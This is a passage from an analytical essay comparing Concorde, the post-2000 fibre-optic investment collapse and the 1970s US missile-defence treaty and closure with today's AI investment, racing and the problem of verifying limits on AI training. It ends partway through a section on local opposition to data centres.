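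The court would probably have required Britain to compensate France for its losses if Britain withdrew on its own. Suppose finishing the aircraft would cost another £400 million, shared equally. If Britain stayed, it would pay £200 million. If it left and France finished the aircraft alone, France would have to pay Britain's £200 million share and could claim it back as damages. Britain would save nothing and lose its half of the sales. If the remaining cost rose to £600 million, Britain's share and the damages would both rise to £300 million. Rising costs, which ordinarily give a partner a reason to stop, therefore gave Britain no reason to withdraw on its own.

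Britain could save money by leaving only if France also gave up, chose not to sue, or lost in court. Jenkins later heard from senior sources that France had been close to giving in. M. J. Michell, a former official on the project, learned years afterwards that the French ministry's lawyers had expected to lose. But Handel Davies, who dealt with French officials at the time, had no doubt that they wanted to sue. Jenkins thought a private approach would probably have persuaded the French to end the project quietly, and that Britain had saved Concorde by announcing its decision first.

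### What it would have cost to leave

In January 1968 the Cabinet considered cancellation again. On the figures it had, cancelling would save about £200 million, but Britain would owe its own manufacturers about £50 million and might owe France up to £200 million in compensation. If France was certain to win the full amount, Britain would lose £50 million by leaving. The Cabinet also expected to spend another £100 million if it waited until the spring of 1969, when it might have a better legal case.

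| | January 1968 | Spring 1969, on the 1968 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Spending avoided by cancelling | £200 million | £100 million |
| Payments to British manufacturers | £50 million | £50 million |
| Damages if France sued and won | £200 million | £200 million |
| Cancelling saves money if the chance of paying damages is below | 75% | 25% |

The last row assumes the damages would stay the same. In January 1968 the attorney general advised that Britain had no legal grounds for leaving, so the risk was probably above 75%. By March 1969 he put the chance of "unacceptable costs" at fifty-fifty, according to *Concorde’s first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), a British government history article. Waiting improved Britain's legal position, but on these figures it reduced the possible savings even faster.

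Ministers suspected that the £200 million forecast was too low, and Concorde eventually cost British taxpayers about £880 million. A more accurate forecast would have made a joint cancellation more attractive to both governments. It would have done less to strengthen the case for Britain withdrawing alone, because the damages would also have grown.

### Why the costs rose

In 1962 the British Cabinet expected Concorde's development to cost £150 million to £170 million. Later totals range from £1.1 billion to more than £1.7 billion, depending on what they include. British prices nearly tripled between 1962 and 1976, so inflation explains part of the increase, but the engineers also had to redesign the aircraft at least twice.

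Only about 6% of Concorde's take-off weight was passengers and baggage, so small changes to one part forced changes throughout the design. At one point the aircraft became too heavy for its wheels. Larger wheels did not fit inside the wing, so the engineers added a bulge, which increased air resistance. The aircraft then needed more fuel, a stronger structure to carry the fuel, and still larger wheels.

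In 1967 Peter Champion, an analyst at the British manufacturer, compared Concorde with earlier projects and predicted its weight growth almost exactly. His managing director at first told him to tear the paper up. Champion's forecast was about money the governments had not yet spent, so the company's mistake was optimism about the future. Either government could have made the same mistake without caring about past spending.

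### Sunk costs and the "Concorde fallacy"

By June 1966, Britain had spent about £40 million of the £250 million it expected to pay as its share of Concorde's development. The Cabinet Secretary warned the prime minister that month that leaving the project could cost nearly as much as staying, because of the treaty. Sunk costs can explain little of Britain's decision to continue in 1964 or 1966, when it had spent so little.

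The treaty explains less of what happened in 1974. By then almost every airline had lost interest, and British and French officials agreed that this was a "fundamental change of circumstance", which might allow a country to leave the treaty legally. According to the historian Takeshi Sakade, Prime Minister Harold Wilson preferred to cancel and pay the costs, while France wanted to build 19 aircraft instead of 16. Unions in both countries wanted to continue, and Tony Benn, the minister responsible, represented a constituency in Bristol, where about 8,000 people had worked on Concorde in 1969. In July, Wilson and President Giscard d'Estaing agreed to finish the 16 aircraft already authorised and to commit to no more.

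That agreement was a partial reversal. The manufacturers had proposed completing 60 aircraft by the end of 1981, but the two governments stopped at 16. By then they had spent most of the development money, which is when a government trying to justify past spending would be most tempted to continue.

Some sunk-cost reasoning probably did occur. Michell remembered a constant feeling that all would be well once the project got past its next difficulty. In 1964 Jenkins had worried that the public would notice £200 million in damages far more than the money saved by stopping. His worry shows how a politician can prefer a large gradual loss to a smaller visible one, though it isn't quite the sunk-cost error, since the damages lay in the future.

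The phrase "Concorde fallacy" came from biologists. In 1972 Robert Trivers suggested that an animal that had put more effort into its young would be less willing to desert them. Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle objected in 1976 that only future benefits should matter, and compared the mistake with Britain's spending on Concorde. Coleman and Gross (1991), in *Parental Investment Theory*, credit the phrase itself to later papers by Patrick Weatherhead and by Dawkins and Jane Brockmann.

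Coleman and Gross argue that the idea is misleading even for animals. If two birds each have two eggs, but one began with four and lost two, the one that began with four has used more energy and may have less left for future broods. Its present eggs are therefore worth more to it, relative to any it might lay later, so it has good reason to defend them harder.

The comparison with Concorde was also made before historians could read the Cabinet papers, which stayed closed for 30 years. Those papers show that ministers repeatedly asked whether they could withdraw from the project. The error that experiments on escalation of commitment try to isolate may have played some part, but the term "Concorde fallacy" describes the British government of the 1960s poorly.

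### What the rivals gained

By 1967 sixteen airlines had reserved places for 74 Concordes without promising to buy them. Many had also reserved American supersonic transports (SSTs) so that competitors could not get ahead of them. When Congress cancelled the SST, the pressure to keep up with competitors eased and Concorde's prospects worsened. Pan American and TWA gave up their places in January 1973, and the other airlines outside Britain and France soon lost interest.

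British Airways and Air France acquired 14 of the 16 production aircraft. British Airways paid £164 million for five and a token sum for two more, and the government later wrote off £160 million of that. Once it no longer had to recover the purchase price, the airline made an operating profit on Concorde, mainly on the New York route. The aircraft was worth operating even though it had never been worth building, and it stayed in service until 2003.

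The Soviet Tu-144 was even less successful. It was the first supersonic airliner to fly, in December 1968, but it carried passengers for only about seven months, from November 1977 to June 1978. A French engineer who worked on Concorde told Owen's seminar that the Tu-144 had about half of Concorde's range, because its engines had to burn extra fuel throughout the supersonic part of the flight.

The United States lost the money it had spent, the jobs at Boeing and some experience with supersonic design, but it did not lose the airliner market. Boeing's slower 747, in service since 1970, carried far more passengers at a much lower cost per seat. The United States also controlled access to the most valuable route. The operator of New York's Kennedy Airport banned Concorde in 1976, and the British and French airlines had to fight in American courts until late 1977 to begin service there.

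Airbus, which built conventional airliners, became Europe's lasting challenger to Boeing. The British government left the Airbus programme in 1969 while continuing with Concorde, and rejoined ten years later. France stayed in both programmes. French officials had seen Concorde partly as a way to build up their industry in Toulouse, now the home of Airbus, so France may have gained skills that are not reflected in Concorde's sales figures. It could probably have gained many of them more cheaply by starting with Airbus.

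The warning that rivals would win was therefore wrong about supersonic airliners. This was partly luck, because Congress could not have counted in March 1971 on the 1973 oil crisis, which made aircraft that burned a lot of fuel much harder to sell. But the sonic boom and the doubtful economics were already known, and they applied to the rivals too. In the race game described earlier, each side races because winning alone is the best outcome, but the countries that carried on without the United States gained very little.

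### Where AI differs

Boeing had no SST to sell and would not continue without public money, so Congress could stop the project by declining to fund it. AI developers already have large revenues, and a government that wanted to stop privately financed AI development would have to pass a law, refuse permits or persuade the companies.

AI also has military uses. The United States gave up no important weapon when it cancelled its supersonic airliner, because air forces already had supersonic aircraft. But a model that can find weaknesses in software is useful both to customers and to intelligence agencies and armed forces, so a government that stopped while others continued might lose military and intelligence capabilities as well as sales.

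A lead in AI may also differ from Concorde's two-year lead in flight testing, which did not help its makers build the next supersonic airliner because nobody wanted to buy one. An AI developer can use its present models to help build better ones, so a rival that continued might pull further ahead each year. American airlines could have bought Concorde if it had been a success, but a country that stopped developing AI could not count on a rival to sell it the best model.

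## The collapse of fibre-optic investment after 2000

Private investors paid for the optical fibre that telephone and internet companies laid in the late 1990s, whereas the American supersonic airliner depended on public money that Congress could refuse. Between 2000 and 2002 most of the fibre investors stopped investing, though no law, vote or treaty forced them to. They lost most of their money, but the cables stayed in the ground and internet traffic kept growing.

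### What the companies built, and with whose money

Optical fibre is a strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. In the 1990s engineers were learning to send many colours of light down one strand, each with its own stream of data. In 1996 a new American law also opened local and long-distance telephone markets to competition. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the telecommunications boom from 1997 and argues that these changes made the market's future very hard to forecast.

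*Fundamental instability* (Noam, 2006) reports that spending on long-distance networks grew by 29% a year from 1996 to 2001, so it more than tripled. Most of a network's cost comes before it has any customers, and carrying one more call costs almost nothing. Each company therefore wanted to be the largest. Stock analysts encouraged this by valuing companies partly on how many miles of fibre they owned.

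Carriers raised the money by selling shares and bonds and by borrowing from banks and equipment makers. The industry's debts passed $1 trillion worldwide.

### The claim that traffic doubled every hundred days

Many builders relied on a false claim, repeated by executives, officials and journalists, that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratories, and his colleague Kerry Coffman gathered the available measurements and found that traffic on the main American networks was doubling about once a year.

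Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that anyone could have checked the claim with simple arithmetic. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. The main American networks carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. At that rate, each of 500 million users would have accounted for 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and were typically online for less than an hour a day.

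Traffic did grow that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996. The hundred-day figure came from UUNet, the internet subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. In messages to a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko (2010) wrote that UUNet's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network. But an April 1998 US Commerce Department paper credited UUNet with an estimate that all internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. In 2000 James Crowe, head of the carrier Level 3, told financial analysts that such growth proved the supply of fibre could not meet demand.

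The internet was also only a small part of the traffic on long-distance networks. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* gives each use's share of traffic and growth rate at the end of 1997. The last two columns of the table below project those figures four years ahead.

| Use | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) | Size if internet traffic doubled every 100 days |
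|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 | about 250,000 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 | about 250,000 |

Real demand therefore grew about fourfold. Over the same four years, carriers increased their miles of long-distance fibre fivefold, and better equipment let each strand carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Someone who believed the hundred-day figure would have expected demand to grow 2,500-fold, and would have thought even this increase in capacity far too small.

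A company with a sound forecast could also fail. Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, planned on demand doubling every year. It expected that shortages of undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits would keep rivals out, but rivals who expected faster growth obtained all three and built their own cables.

### Suppliers that lent to their customers

Some of the lenders were network equipment manufacturers, which lent carriers the money to buy their products. This is called vendor financing. If a manufacturer lends a new carrier $100 million and the carrier spends it all on the manufacturer's equipment, the manufacturer can report $100 million of sales at once, before it knows whether the carrier can repay the loan.

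Lucent, then the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, had $7.2 billion of vendor financing commitments in March 2000, about 19% of its previous year's sales, according to CFO magazine. Its Canadian rival Nortel had $4.1 billion at the end of that year. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, a carrier that filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, as eWeek reported in *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

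Tunguz, a technology investor, estimates that manufacturers failed to collect between 33% and 80% of their loan portfolios. The range is too wide to show the total loss. When a customer failed, the manufacturer was left with a bad loan and also lost that customer's future orders.

Carriers also inflated one another's sales. If two carriers each sell the other $100 million of network capacity and record it as revenue, both appear to have grown, although neither has gained a paying user. Critics accused Global Crossing's managers of using such swaps to raise reported revenue, and the company later restated its earnings for 2000 and 2001, according to CRN's *Global Crossing Emerging From Bankruptcy*.

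### The collapse

American technology shares began to fall in March 2000. By Tunguz's account, the new local telephone companies could still raise billions of dollars in January 2001 but could raise nothing by April. Forty-seven of them went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003.

Larger companies followed. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom, which reported $107 billion of assets, filed that July in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Its managers had hidden billions of dollars of costs. Most of its bondholders eventually received about 36 cents on the dollar.

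Capital investment in the industry fell by half, according to Noam. Carriers quickly cut their equipment purchases, and revenue at Lucent, an equipment maker, fell from $21.3 billion in the financial year 2001 to $12.3 billion in 2002 and $8.5 billion in 2003. Lucent's workforce fell from 153,000 in 1999 to 29,800 in 2006, according to Lazonick and March in *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*, though some of those workers had moved to businesses that Lucent spun off. American telecommunications companies cut more than 180,000 jobs in 2001 and 2002. Worldwide, the industry's shares lost about $4 trillion in value.

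Odlyzko (2005), in *Technobubbles*, blames the collapse mainly on overestimates of demand that people could have recognised at the time, although fraud attracted most of the public's attention. Honest accounts would have exposed WorldCom's troubles sooner, but they would not have created demand for its unused cable capacity.

The damage to the rest of the economy is harder to judge. The fall in technology investment contributed to a short recession in the United States in 2001. The OECD paper *After the telecommunications bubble* found that the industry's restructuring had a relatively small effect on the overall economy but a severe one on equipment suppliers.

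### What happened to the cables

Use of the networks kept growing even though investment had collapsed. Long-distance minutes, data traffic and mobile calls grew at double-digit rates through the slump, and Odlyzko points out that the industry's total revenue from services also kept rising.

Growing traffic did not protect the owners of long-distance cables, because prices fell faster. Circuit prices dropped by 50% to 70% a year between 1998 and 2003, according to Noam. If a carrier's traffic doubles in a year while its price falls by 60%, its revenue falls by 20%. Some carriers had also left more than 90% of their fibre "dark", meaning it carried no data.

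Bankruptcy let new owners charge these low prices and still make money. Global Crossing, once worth more than $50 billion, owed creditors $12.4 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing to Be Sold at Bargain-Basement Price*. In the final sale, a company owned by Singapore's government bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. That price values the whole business at about $400 million, less than 2% of the $22 billion of assets it had declared. Caslon, an Australian research firm, reports an OECD estimate that American companies sold foreign buyers over $30 billion of international network infrastructure for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004. A buyer at that price had to earn a return on only 13 cents for every dollar the network had cost to build.

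The unused capacity took years to fill. Potential capacity had grown 125 times more than demand, so if the networks were about full in 1997 and traffic doubled every year, demand would catch up after about seven years. Slow home connections limited traffic for part of that time. As faster connections spread, services such as YouTube (opened in 2005) and Netflix's video streaming (begun in 2007) could use the cheap long-distance capacity.

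The trenches and pipes that carriers paid heavily to dig and lay around 2000 stayed useful longer than the fibre inside them. Carriers apparently never used much of that fibre, because manufacturers soon offered a better kind. But carriers had often buried four pipes and put fibre in only one, so they could later push the new fibre through the other three. The usual argument that a crash leaves something useful behind therefore overstates the value of the original fibre.

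### Whether AI investment is a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay more for an asset than its future earnings can justify. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) argues that no single test can show whether AI is a bubble, and that the danger may lie in one layer of the industry while others are sound. This happened in telecommunications, where mobile services boomed while equipment makers and long-distance carriers collapsed.

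Official warnings grew stronger during 2026. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published *Financing the AI boom* (2026) in January. The paper described the risks to the economy and the financial system as moderate, but noted that share prices had risen far above what debt markets implied. In June, the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* compared the AI boom with the canal, railway and dotcom booms, each of which began with a real breakthrough and ended in falling investment and a recession.

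The BIS thinks AI companies may overspend because they expect only a few winners. In an invented example, five companies compete for a market worth $1,000 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each does best to spend $160 billion if the others do the same, so together they spend $800 billion and gain $200 billion. If the market turns out to be worth half as much, they lose $300 billion between them, although each chose sensibly given what it knew. In the BIS's own, more detailed model, the companies' combined gain also shrinks as their spending rises, and it could become a loss if AI disappoints.

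AI companies and their investors reply that customers already want more computing power than anyone can supply. The BIS itself describes shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. This is better evidence of demand than Level 3 had in 2000, when much of the industry's fibre was unused and prices were collapsing. But it supports the construction already under way more than what is planned for 2030. A shortage can also cause a later glut, because companies sign long contracts to secure supply and the new capacity may arrive after demand has slowed.

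The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, thinks AI companies may end up like airlines, with heavy costs, fierce competition and small profits (Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). This could happen even if the models keep improving, since airlines provide a valuable service and still often lose money.

Others expect the data centres to survive whatever happens to investors. In a 2025 Financial Times column reprinted in The Irish Times, the economic historian Carlota Perez said she had never seen a technology's golden age arrive without a crash. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, argues that governments might rescue the industry because they want AI for surveillance and administration. Such a rescue would resemble the German guarantee for synthetic petrol in the 1930s. OpenAI has already suggested a public backstop for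 data-centre financing, though it backed away after an outcry.

### How the two booms compare

AI use is growing fast, as internet traffic was in 2000, so the crucial comparison is between demand and the capacity companies have on order. Forecasters could again go wrong by assuming that a short burst of growth will last for years. They also have to allow for falling prices. If AI use triples while the price of each task falls by three-quarters, revenue drops by a quarter.

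The largest AI builders are financially much stronger than the carriers were, many of which were new companies that needed fresh loans to survive. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have large profits from other businesses and could cut their orders heavily without going bankrupt. That makes a wave of forced sales less likely, but it may make a sudden fall in orders more likely, because a profitable company can stop buying as soon as its managers change their minds. Oracle and the smaller companies that rent out chips are less able to absorb losses.

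Debt is growing among the businesses that supply these large companies, as well as at the companies themselves. The BIS singles out the contractors that build data centres, whose finances are comparatively weak. Outside investors own many of the buildings, and if a hyperscaler uses an exit clause in its lease, a landlord without a value guarantee may be unable to repay its lenders. The BIS warns that companies disclose these terms poorly and that some may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender.

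Circular deals are common in both booms. Today a chip maker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer, which promises to buy its chips or computing power. The BIS finds that such arrangements account for a sizeable share of the industry's financing and future revenue. A stake is safer for the developer than a loan like Lucent's, because it requires no repayments that could push the developer into bankruptcy. But the supplier, like Lucent, stands to lose both its investment and its future sales if the developer fails. Nvidia's proposed guarantee for OpenAI's data centre in Ohio is closer to the old vendor financing, because Nvidia would owe money if OpenAI could not pay.

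The most important difference between fibre and AI chips is how long they last. An owner of dark fibre could wait seven years for demand, but most AI chips will be worn out or outdated by then. If demand doubled every year, it would absorb a fourfold excess of chips in two years, but the chips would wear out or become outdated before it absorbed an excess as large as that of fibre. Buildings, grid connections and power stations would keep their value longer, as the buried pipes did, and a later owner could install new chips in the buildings.

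### What a bust would do to AI models

A bust would probably not reduce the use of existing models much, because owners would keep running their chips as long as the income covered the running costs. If bankrupt owners sold their data centres cheaply, the new owners could charge less, and people might use AI more. Some products would disappear, especially those that companies now sell below cost, but customers could switch to a surviving developer or to a model they can download.

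Training would suffer more, because its costs come before any income. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, so it depends on investors in a way that Alphabet does not. If that funding stopped, developers in its position would have to delay or shrink their largest training runs. This would slow progress, because larger runs still produce better models (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The *International AI Safety Report*, the source of that finding, also notes that a growing share of improvement comes from later stages, such as refining a trained model or giving it more computing power when it answers. Developers could continue some of that work on a smaller budget.

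Cheap computing power would offset part of the loss. If a developer's training budget fell by half and the price of renting chips fell by three-quarters, the developer could rent twice as much computing power as before. This would last only until the chips wore out, and by then better chips might also be arriving more slowly, because equipment makers cut research when their customers stop buying. Telecommunications research withered after 2000, according to Noam, and the industry did not stabilise until 2004.

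The developers most likely to survive a bust are those with profits from other businesses, and they could hire the failed companies' researchers and buy their chips. Frontier training would then continue at fewer companies. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, fewer competitors usually means a larger lead and more room for caution, but the companies left after a bust would be the richest, not necessarily the most careful.

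## The American missile defence system closed after a treaty

Fibre companies stopped building when investors stopped funding them. The United States and the Soviet Union, which could rely on taxes instead, both began in the 1960s to build defences against each other's nuclear missiles. In 1972 they agreed to limit those defences severely, and in 1976 the United States shut its only site a few months after finishing it. Rival states can therefore reverse an investment, although in this case many of their own experts thought the defences would not work.

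### What Sentinel was meant to do

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads with radar and destroys them with interceptor missiles. The American interceptors of the 1960s carried nuclear warheads. The Spartan, with a range of about 400 miles, would explode above the atmosphere, and the faster Sprint would attack whatever got through.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, resisted the army's requests for a missile defence system for years, partly because attack was cheaper than defence. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, cites a 1964 study which estimated that to keep 70% of Americans alive in a nuclear war, the United States would have to spend at least $2 on limiting damage for every $1 the Soviet Union spent on causing more. Keeping 90% alive would take $6.

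President Johnson overruled McNamara in 1967, fearing that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap". That September McNamara announced Sentinel, a thin defence against the few missiles that China might have in the 1970s. The plan included 480 Spartan and 192 Sprint interceptors (Lang, 2015, *SMDC History*), far too few to stop a full Soviet attack.

### Why each side feared the other's defences

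The United States and the Soviet Union each relied on being able to strike back after a surprise attack. Suppose each has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The victim could still fire the remaining 100 at the attacker's cities, which gives the attacker a strong reason not to start. If the attacker has 100 reliable interceptors, it might stop all 100 missiles, even though the interceptors would be almost useless against 1,000. A country that sees its rival building interceptors therefore has reason to build more missiles, and the rival then wants more interceptors.

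The Soviet system around Moscow had fewer than 100 interceptors, and Soviet scientists described it as purely defensive. According to *Stopping Sentinel* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), the system still gave the Pentagon an excuse to develop thousands of MIRVs, warheads that a single missile can send to separate targets. American war plans also called for massive nuclear strikes on Soviet missile defences at the start of a war, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned* (2017).

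### The residents' revolt

Spartan's long range meant that Sentinel's bases did not have to be near cities. But some Pentagon officials wanted to keep the option of a larger system against the Soviet Union, and eight of the first ten areas the army announced were near major cities.

In Seattle, the army wanted to use Fort Lawton, an old base that the city planned to turn into a park. Near Chicago, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory read about a proposed missile site in his local newspaper. He and his colleagues studied the subject for two weeks and then went to the press. On 15 November 1968, Chicago newspapers ran headlines about nuclear missiles in the city's western suburbs. One possible site was the town dump in Westchester. "We'd rather have the dump," said a resident who was collecting signatures. At a public meeting there, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people opposed the missiles.

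The army moved the two sites to Bainbridge Island, near Seattle, and Libertyville, north of Chicago, but met opposition in both places. At Libertyville the physicists handed out maps of the 60 square miles that an accidental explosion would flatten.

Contractors had already started work on Sentinel near Boston. On 29 January 1969, about 1,800 people attended a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, where some shouted down the army's speakers. The Pentagon halted all work on the system eight days later.

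An accidental explosion was unlikely, and most of the scientists worried more about the arms race. Primack and von Hippel admit that some of them were disillusioned that residents had objected mainly to bombs near their homes.

### Safeguard and the tied vote

On 14 March 1969 President Nixon kept the programme but changed where its missiles would go. His version, called Safeguard, used almost the same equipment and would have up to twelve sites, beginning with two beside fields of Minuteman nuclear missiles in Montana and North Dakota. Its first task was to protect the Minuteman missiles so that the United States could retaliate after a Soviet attack.

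Moving the sites addressed suburban residents' complaint, but the protests had already made missile defence a national issue. Congress now heard from outside scientists as well as the Pentagon, and many of the scientists testified against the system.

On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith that would have stopped Safeguard. Many accounts credit Vice President Spiro Agnew's casting vote with saving the system, but a tied amendment fails, as Time's *Nation* pointed out, so his vote only made the result 50 to 51. The amendment would have passed if one more senator had sided with Smith. The same day, senators voted 51 to 49 against a milder amendment that allowed research but no deployment, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55*.

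In 1970 the Senate approved two more sites at missile fields but refused to fund four others intended mainly for defence against China. The vote for the two sites was close, and came after a White House aide showed wavering senators a telegram in which the chief American arms negotiator called the sites essential to his talks with the Soviet Union.

### The treaty of 1972 and the protocol of 1974

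Those talks had begun in November 1969. In April 1970 the Americans offered to limit each country to defending its capital, and the Soviet side promptly accepted. This embarrassed the Nixon administration, which was asking Congress for money to defend missile fields, not Washington. The two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty two years later, on 26 May 1972, and the Senate approved it by 88 to 2.

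The Department of State (1972) explained the treaty's terms in a letter to Nixon. Each country could defend its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The centres of the two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that they could not merge into a wider shield. The treaty banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Each country had to place new early-warning radars at its edge, facing outwards, which made them less useful for defending its interior. The United States had to dismantle the site it had begun building in Montana.

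A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area each. The Soviet Union kept Moscow's defences and the United States kept the site in North Dakota.

Soviet leaders had long refused to admit foreign inspectors, so the treaty relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide anything from them. A joint commission handled questions about suspicious activity.

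The checks worked, though slowly. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. Soviet leaders denied the violation until 1989 and then agreed to dismantle the radar.

### Closure in North Dakota

The North Dakota site had 30 Spartan and 70 Sprint missiles. It became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to close it. The Senate agreed in November but kept one large radar for early warning. Operators switched off the main computers on 10 February 1976. *MSR Deactivation* points out that the site had been able to provide a limited defence since April 1975, contrary to the popular story that it worked for only one day.

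The army had already planned to close the site in July 1976, according to Schwartz (1997), in *Missile Defense*, so Congress brought the closure forward by only a few months. Safeguard had cost nearly $6 billion, or over $30 billion in 2010 prices by Spinardi's estimate.

Nearby towns had borrowed and built for a larger population. The Historic American Engineering Record's *Phase-Out / Abandonment of the SRMSC* reports that Langdon lost 45% of its people. Another town could no longer afford a technician to read the meters on its new water system. These communities had a large stake in the site, as Olson's argument about small groups requires, but it still closed.

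### Why Congress gave it up

Officials had doubted Safeguard from the start. One army analysis projected that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out Soviet attack. Each site also depended on a single large radar that an enemy could destroy first. In April 1970 the main contractor, Bell Laboratories, told the White House that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little to defence. By January 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was complaining privately that the government was "justifying a missile defense which won't work". But Congress kept funding the system for several years while many of these doubts were public, so the doubts alone cannot explain the closure.

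The treaty allowed the United States to keep the site, and the Soviet Union kept its own. But the treaty ruled out any expansion, and the Soviet Union was deploying missiles with several warheads each. If each carried five, 20 missiles could use up all 100 interceptors. The House Appropriations Committee concluded that Safeguard's value to the Minuteman force would be "essentially nullified".

The $6 billion was already spent, so closing the site could save only its running costs. Those costs mattered because the remaining benefit was so small. Congress acted as the sunk-cost rule recommends, and it had no long contracts like the hyperscalers' to hold it back. Bell Laboratories wanted to leave missile defence, and the army's specialists preferred a different design.

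Senators had funded such a doubtful system partly because it was useful as a bargaining chip. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), Congress would not have approved the full system under any circumstances, and even the four-site version drew support mainly as a bargaining chip. Nixon told the scientist Jerome Wiesner in 1969 that he needed the system for that purpose. Spinardi doubts that this was Nixon's whole plan, because Nixon also pushed for the defence of cities, which Congress liked least. Whatever Nixon intended, the system had little further use in bargaining once the Soviet Union had signed the treaty.

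Doubts about performance probably made Safeguard expendable, and the treaty made giving it up safer by preventing a nationwide Soviet defence. Soviet leaders also had doubts. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, describes a CIA report that they had scaled back Moscow's defences, probably because they realised a determined attack could overwhelm them. Each government could therefore gain by holding back if the other did, as in the version of the race game where verification is enough.

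The arms race continued in other weapons. The treaty did not limit MIRVs, and American officials saw their freedom to keep deploying them as an advantage.

### The withdrawal in 2002

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. His administration wanted defences against missiles that North Korea or Iraq might build, but the treaty prohibited some of the planned tests. The Reagan administration had tried in the 1980s to reinterpret the treaty to permit tests of space-based defences, but the Clinton administration restored the stricter reading.

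The ABM Treaty's limits lasted nearly 30 years, until about a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved. The treaty survived that long despite an easy exit clause, whereas Britain stayed in the Concorde project partly because its treaty had none. The limits held while both governments preferred them to unrestricted competition. They ended after the threat had changed and research, which the treaty only partly restricted, had produced interceptors that could destroy a warhead by hitting it, without a nuclear explosion.

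AI is changing faster than missile defence did. A limit based on the number or type of today's chips might need revision within a few years as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power.

### What satellites can and cannot check

Compliance with the ABM Treaty was easy to check because the treaty limited large, fixed objects that took years to build. Large data centres share some of these features, but AI training has very few of them.

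| What made missile defences checkable | Large data centres | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites could see radars and launch sites | Yes, from the buildings and their power and cooling equipment | No, because it can look the same as serving customers |
| Construction gave years of warning | Partly, though a shell can fill with chips quickly | No, a run can start on existing chips |
| The limits were simple counts | Partly, since power supply gives only a rough idea of the chips inside | No, the amount of computing is invisible from outside |
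| Two governments controlled all the sites | No, private companies own them in many countries | No, and a developer can rent chips abroad |

Satellites could therefore help verify a halt to new construction, at least at the largest sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, assumes intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest sites are, but would leave the search for smaller sites largely to each country's own authorities.

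A halt to training stronger models would require giving inspectors access to the data centres or their chips. Later nuclear treaties offer a partial precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell one type of missile from another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable measurement can yet show whether an AI system will cause harm. Checking how much computing a developer uses is easier, but it would not show what the resulting model can do.

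Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argue that physical inspections could often replace them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters of chips, under rules that protect trade secrets. Any limit on training agreed between America and China would therefore probably need the kind of access for inspectors that Soviet leaders refused in 1972. It would also have to restrain a technology that both governments already find useful, so each would gain more from cheating than it would have gained from a few extra interceptors.

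## Local opposition to AI data centres in the United States

Many Americans who oppose AI data centres object mainly to having them nearby, as did the suburban residents who fought the Sentinel missile bases. By November 2026 opponents had stopped dozens of projects, New York and Texas had paused approvals, and nearly every place that held a vote on data centres had voted against them. Over the same year the hyperscalers raised their spending plans.

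### What the trackers count

Three organisations publish totals of the projects that opponents have stopped. Data Center Watch, run by the AI security firm 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Heatmap Pro, a data service from the news site Heatmap, surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media, and counts only cancellations. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, also counts projects that communities have stopped (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*).

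The table combines Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* with totals from Fortune, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), and Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
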